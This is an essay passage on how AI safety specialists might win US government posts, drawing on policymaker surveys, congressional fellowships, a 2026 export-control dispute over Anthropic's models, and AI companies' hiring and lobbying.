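Two surveys of senior officials offer a rough check on the usual career advice. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) covered national security officials who had served between 1989 and 2008. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) covered national security, trade and development officials from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations.

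| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who answered | 234 | 291 |
| Response rate | About 25% | About 8% |
| PhD as highest degree | 26% | 17% |
| Law degree as highest degree | Up to 14%, including other professional degrees | 23% |
| Trained mainly in natural or computational sciences | 3% | Not reported |

The law figure understates how common law degrees are in senior posts, because both surveys left out posts that mainly involved legal advice. The United States also has far more people with doctorates than practising lawyers, so a law degree seems more useful than a doctorate for getting a senior policy job. However, people who studied law may be more interested in government to begin with. The samples are too different to show that doctorates became less valuable between the surveys.

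A doctorate in computer science might be especially unhelpful for this kind of post. Only 15 percent of officials in the 2011 survey rated the natural and computational sciences "very useful" to policymakers, while 70 percent gave that rating to history and 64 percent to economics. These officials had mostly served before AI was a national security issue, so the ratings are out of date. Still, all four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force studied law.

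The director of a science agency doesn't always have to be a scientist. Jim O'Neill, Trump's 2026 nominee to lead the National Science Foundation, has no advanced science degree. AIP reports that the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked the Senate for an open hearing and said his background deserved more scrutiny. A research record matters much more for technical posts below the director. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, for example, would have been odd choices to run AI tests if they had no research record.

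The most common credential in the surveys was time in government. The 2011 respondents had served 24 years on average. In the 2022 survey, only 12 of the 248 people who answered had served less than five years. These figures include career officials and count years served after reaching a senior post as well as before it, so they overstate how much experience a newcomer needs.

After accidents, presidents and industry repeatedly chose retired admirals to make a dangerous technology safer. This is better evidence than the surveys, which don't count how many civilian officials had served in the military or intelligence services. Security experience also gets specialists invited to speak. The Office of Rep. Min described a discussion between lawmakers and experts, including Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall warned that the country could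 lose its lead if Congress didn't deal with the security risks of AI.

Experience in Congress is easier to get, and people learn things there that they wouldn't learn from research. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow who worked in the House speaker's office, told Roll Call that seniority and committee seats matter more than good ideas. Harvard's Belfer Center found that congressional offices value fellows as translators and "reality checkers", and see academics and think tank staff mainly as educators and influencers. An AI safety researcher who had spent a year in Congress would therefore have more to offer than knowledge of AI, and would also have people who could vouch for them.

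### Anthropic and the White House

The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how quickly a relationship can affect a technical question. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a Thursday because he was worried that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. By Friday evening the government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it couldn't otherwise comply.

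Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about why that happened. An administration official said Anthropic knew about the weakness and released the model anyway, but some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic first responded to Amazon's report by saying the problem wasn't real. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

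The same source on the administration's side said that Anthropic and the White House "just speak in different languages". Personal dislike had reportedly also contributed to the company's earlier fight with the Pentagon. But these accounts are mostly anonymous and come from people with something to defend, and officials also had a concrete security concern. Calling the dispute a personality clash may make it sound easier to solve than it was.

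Anthropic then brought in an outside cybersecurity expert, whom officials considered a "radical Democrat". Praise from Chris Krebs made things worse. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 and ordered officials to revoke his security clearance in 2025. The expert's politics and admirers seem to have mattered to the administration at least as much as the technical judgement. An AI safety specialist who appeared as a neutral expert for an unpopular company could face the same problem.

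The quarrel didn't stop the government from consulting specialists. The Commerce Department planned to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, the following Monday. Officials who would have objected to a former Anthropic researcher running a testing centre still needed the company's current researchers to explain the models.

### Who gains when companies hire officials

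On 18 June, six days after the government imposed the controls, Dean Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that he had advised the White House on technology for much of 2025 and then moved to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. He had written a newsletter on AI policy before entering government, and his public writing helped rather than hurt him. Elizabeth Kelly and Dan Driscoll also went from government jobs to AI companies.

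Former officials know how agencies make decisions and who there will return their calls. They might use that knowledge to get a company's safety researchers into meetings the researchers couldn't arrange themselves. This would help most during an emergency, when the government needs to understand a model quickly.

However, the company decides which meetings to ask for and what its staff may say in them. A researcher at an independent nonprofit gains nothing from OpenAI's contacts, and may find it harder to be heard if officials hear the company's account first. Each hire also shrinks the pool of people with government experience whom agencies could recruit without worrying about a salary or shares from an AI company. This hiring probably strengthens the companies' access much more than specialists'.

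The companies have also been building relationships through lobbying, training sessions and briefings. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records. OpenAI has also worked with a nonpartisan foundation to train senior House and Senate staff, according to Gizmodo. Transformer reports that company briefings are filling a gap left by Congress's lack of technical staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that the shortage is worst on the right.

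That shortage could be an opportunity for AI safety specialists with Republican connections. Hammond's organisation runs an AI policy fellowship for conservatives, with participants from Congress and the administration. A specialist who had completed it might not attract the objections that a Horizon fellow would, even if the two had the same views on AI risk.

### Consulted but not appointed

The 2022 survey of officials comes closest to distinguishing support for scholars as advisers from support for scholars in government posts. When asked how university scholars should contribute to policymaking, with several answers allowed, about 76 percent of respondents chose "informal advisors" but only 30 percent chose "formal participants". Few officials responded and the question was about scholars in general, but the gap is large. Unfamiliarity with universities probably doesn't explain the gap,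 since 38 percent of respondents had held a post at one.

Consulting specialists commits an official to very little. The official can hear several who disagree, ignore all of them and never explain why. Appointing one means giving that person some authority and answering for their donations, old posts and former employers. So knowledge or a warning that came true may be enough for six members of Congress to consult Soares, or for the Commerce Department to consult Anthropic's researchers. To get a position with decision-making power, they would also need someone powerful who trusted them and would defend their record.

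The difference is smaller for technical posts because the agency needs the knowledge every day. Advisory posts are even closer to ordinary consultation, but the president can still prefer familiar people for them, as Trump did with Condoleezza Rice. Officials also have more ways to get advice without hiring anyone. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27 percent said AI informs their views, up from 17 percent in 2025, which put AI about level with human experts.

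The quickest way for an adviser to get a government job may now be through Congress. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Committee chairs can hire staff without White House approval or a confirmation vote, and they may worry less than this administration does about ties to Democrats or effective altruism. These aren't senior posts, but they can lead to other government work. Houed, for example, went to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy after her year in the speaker's office.
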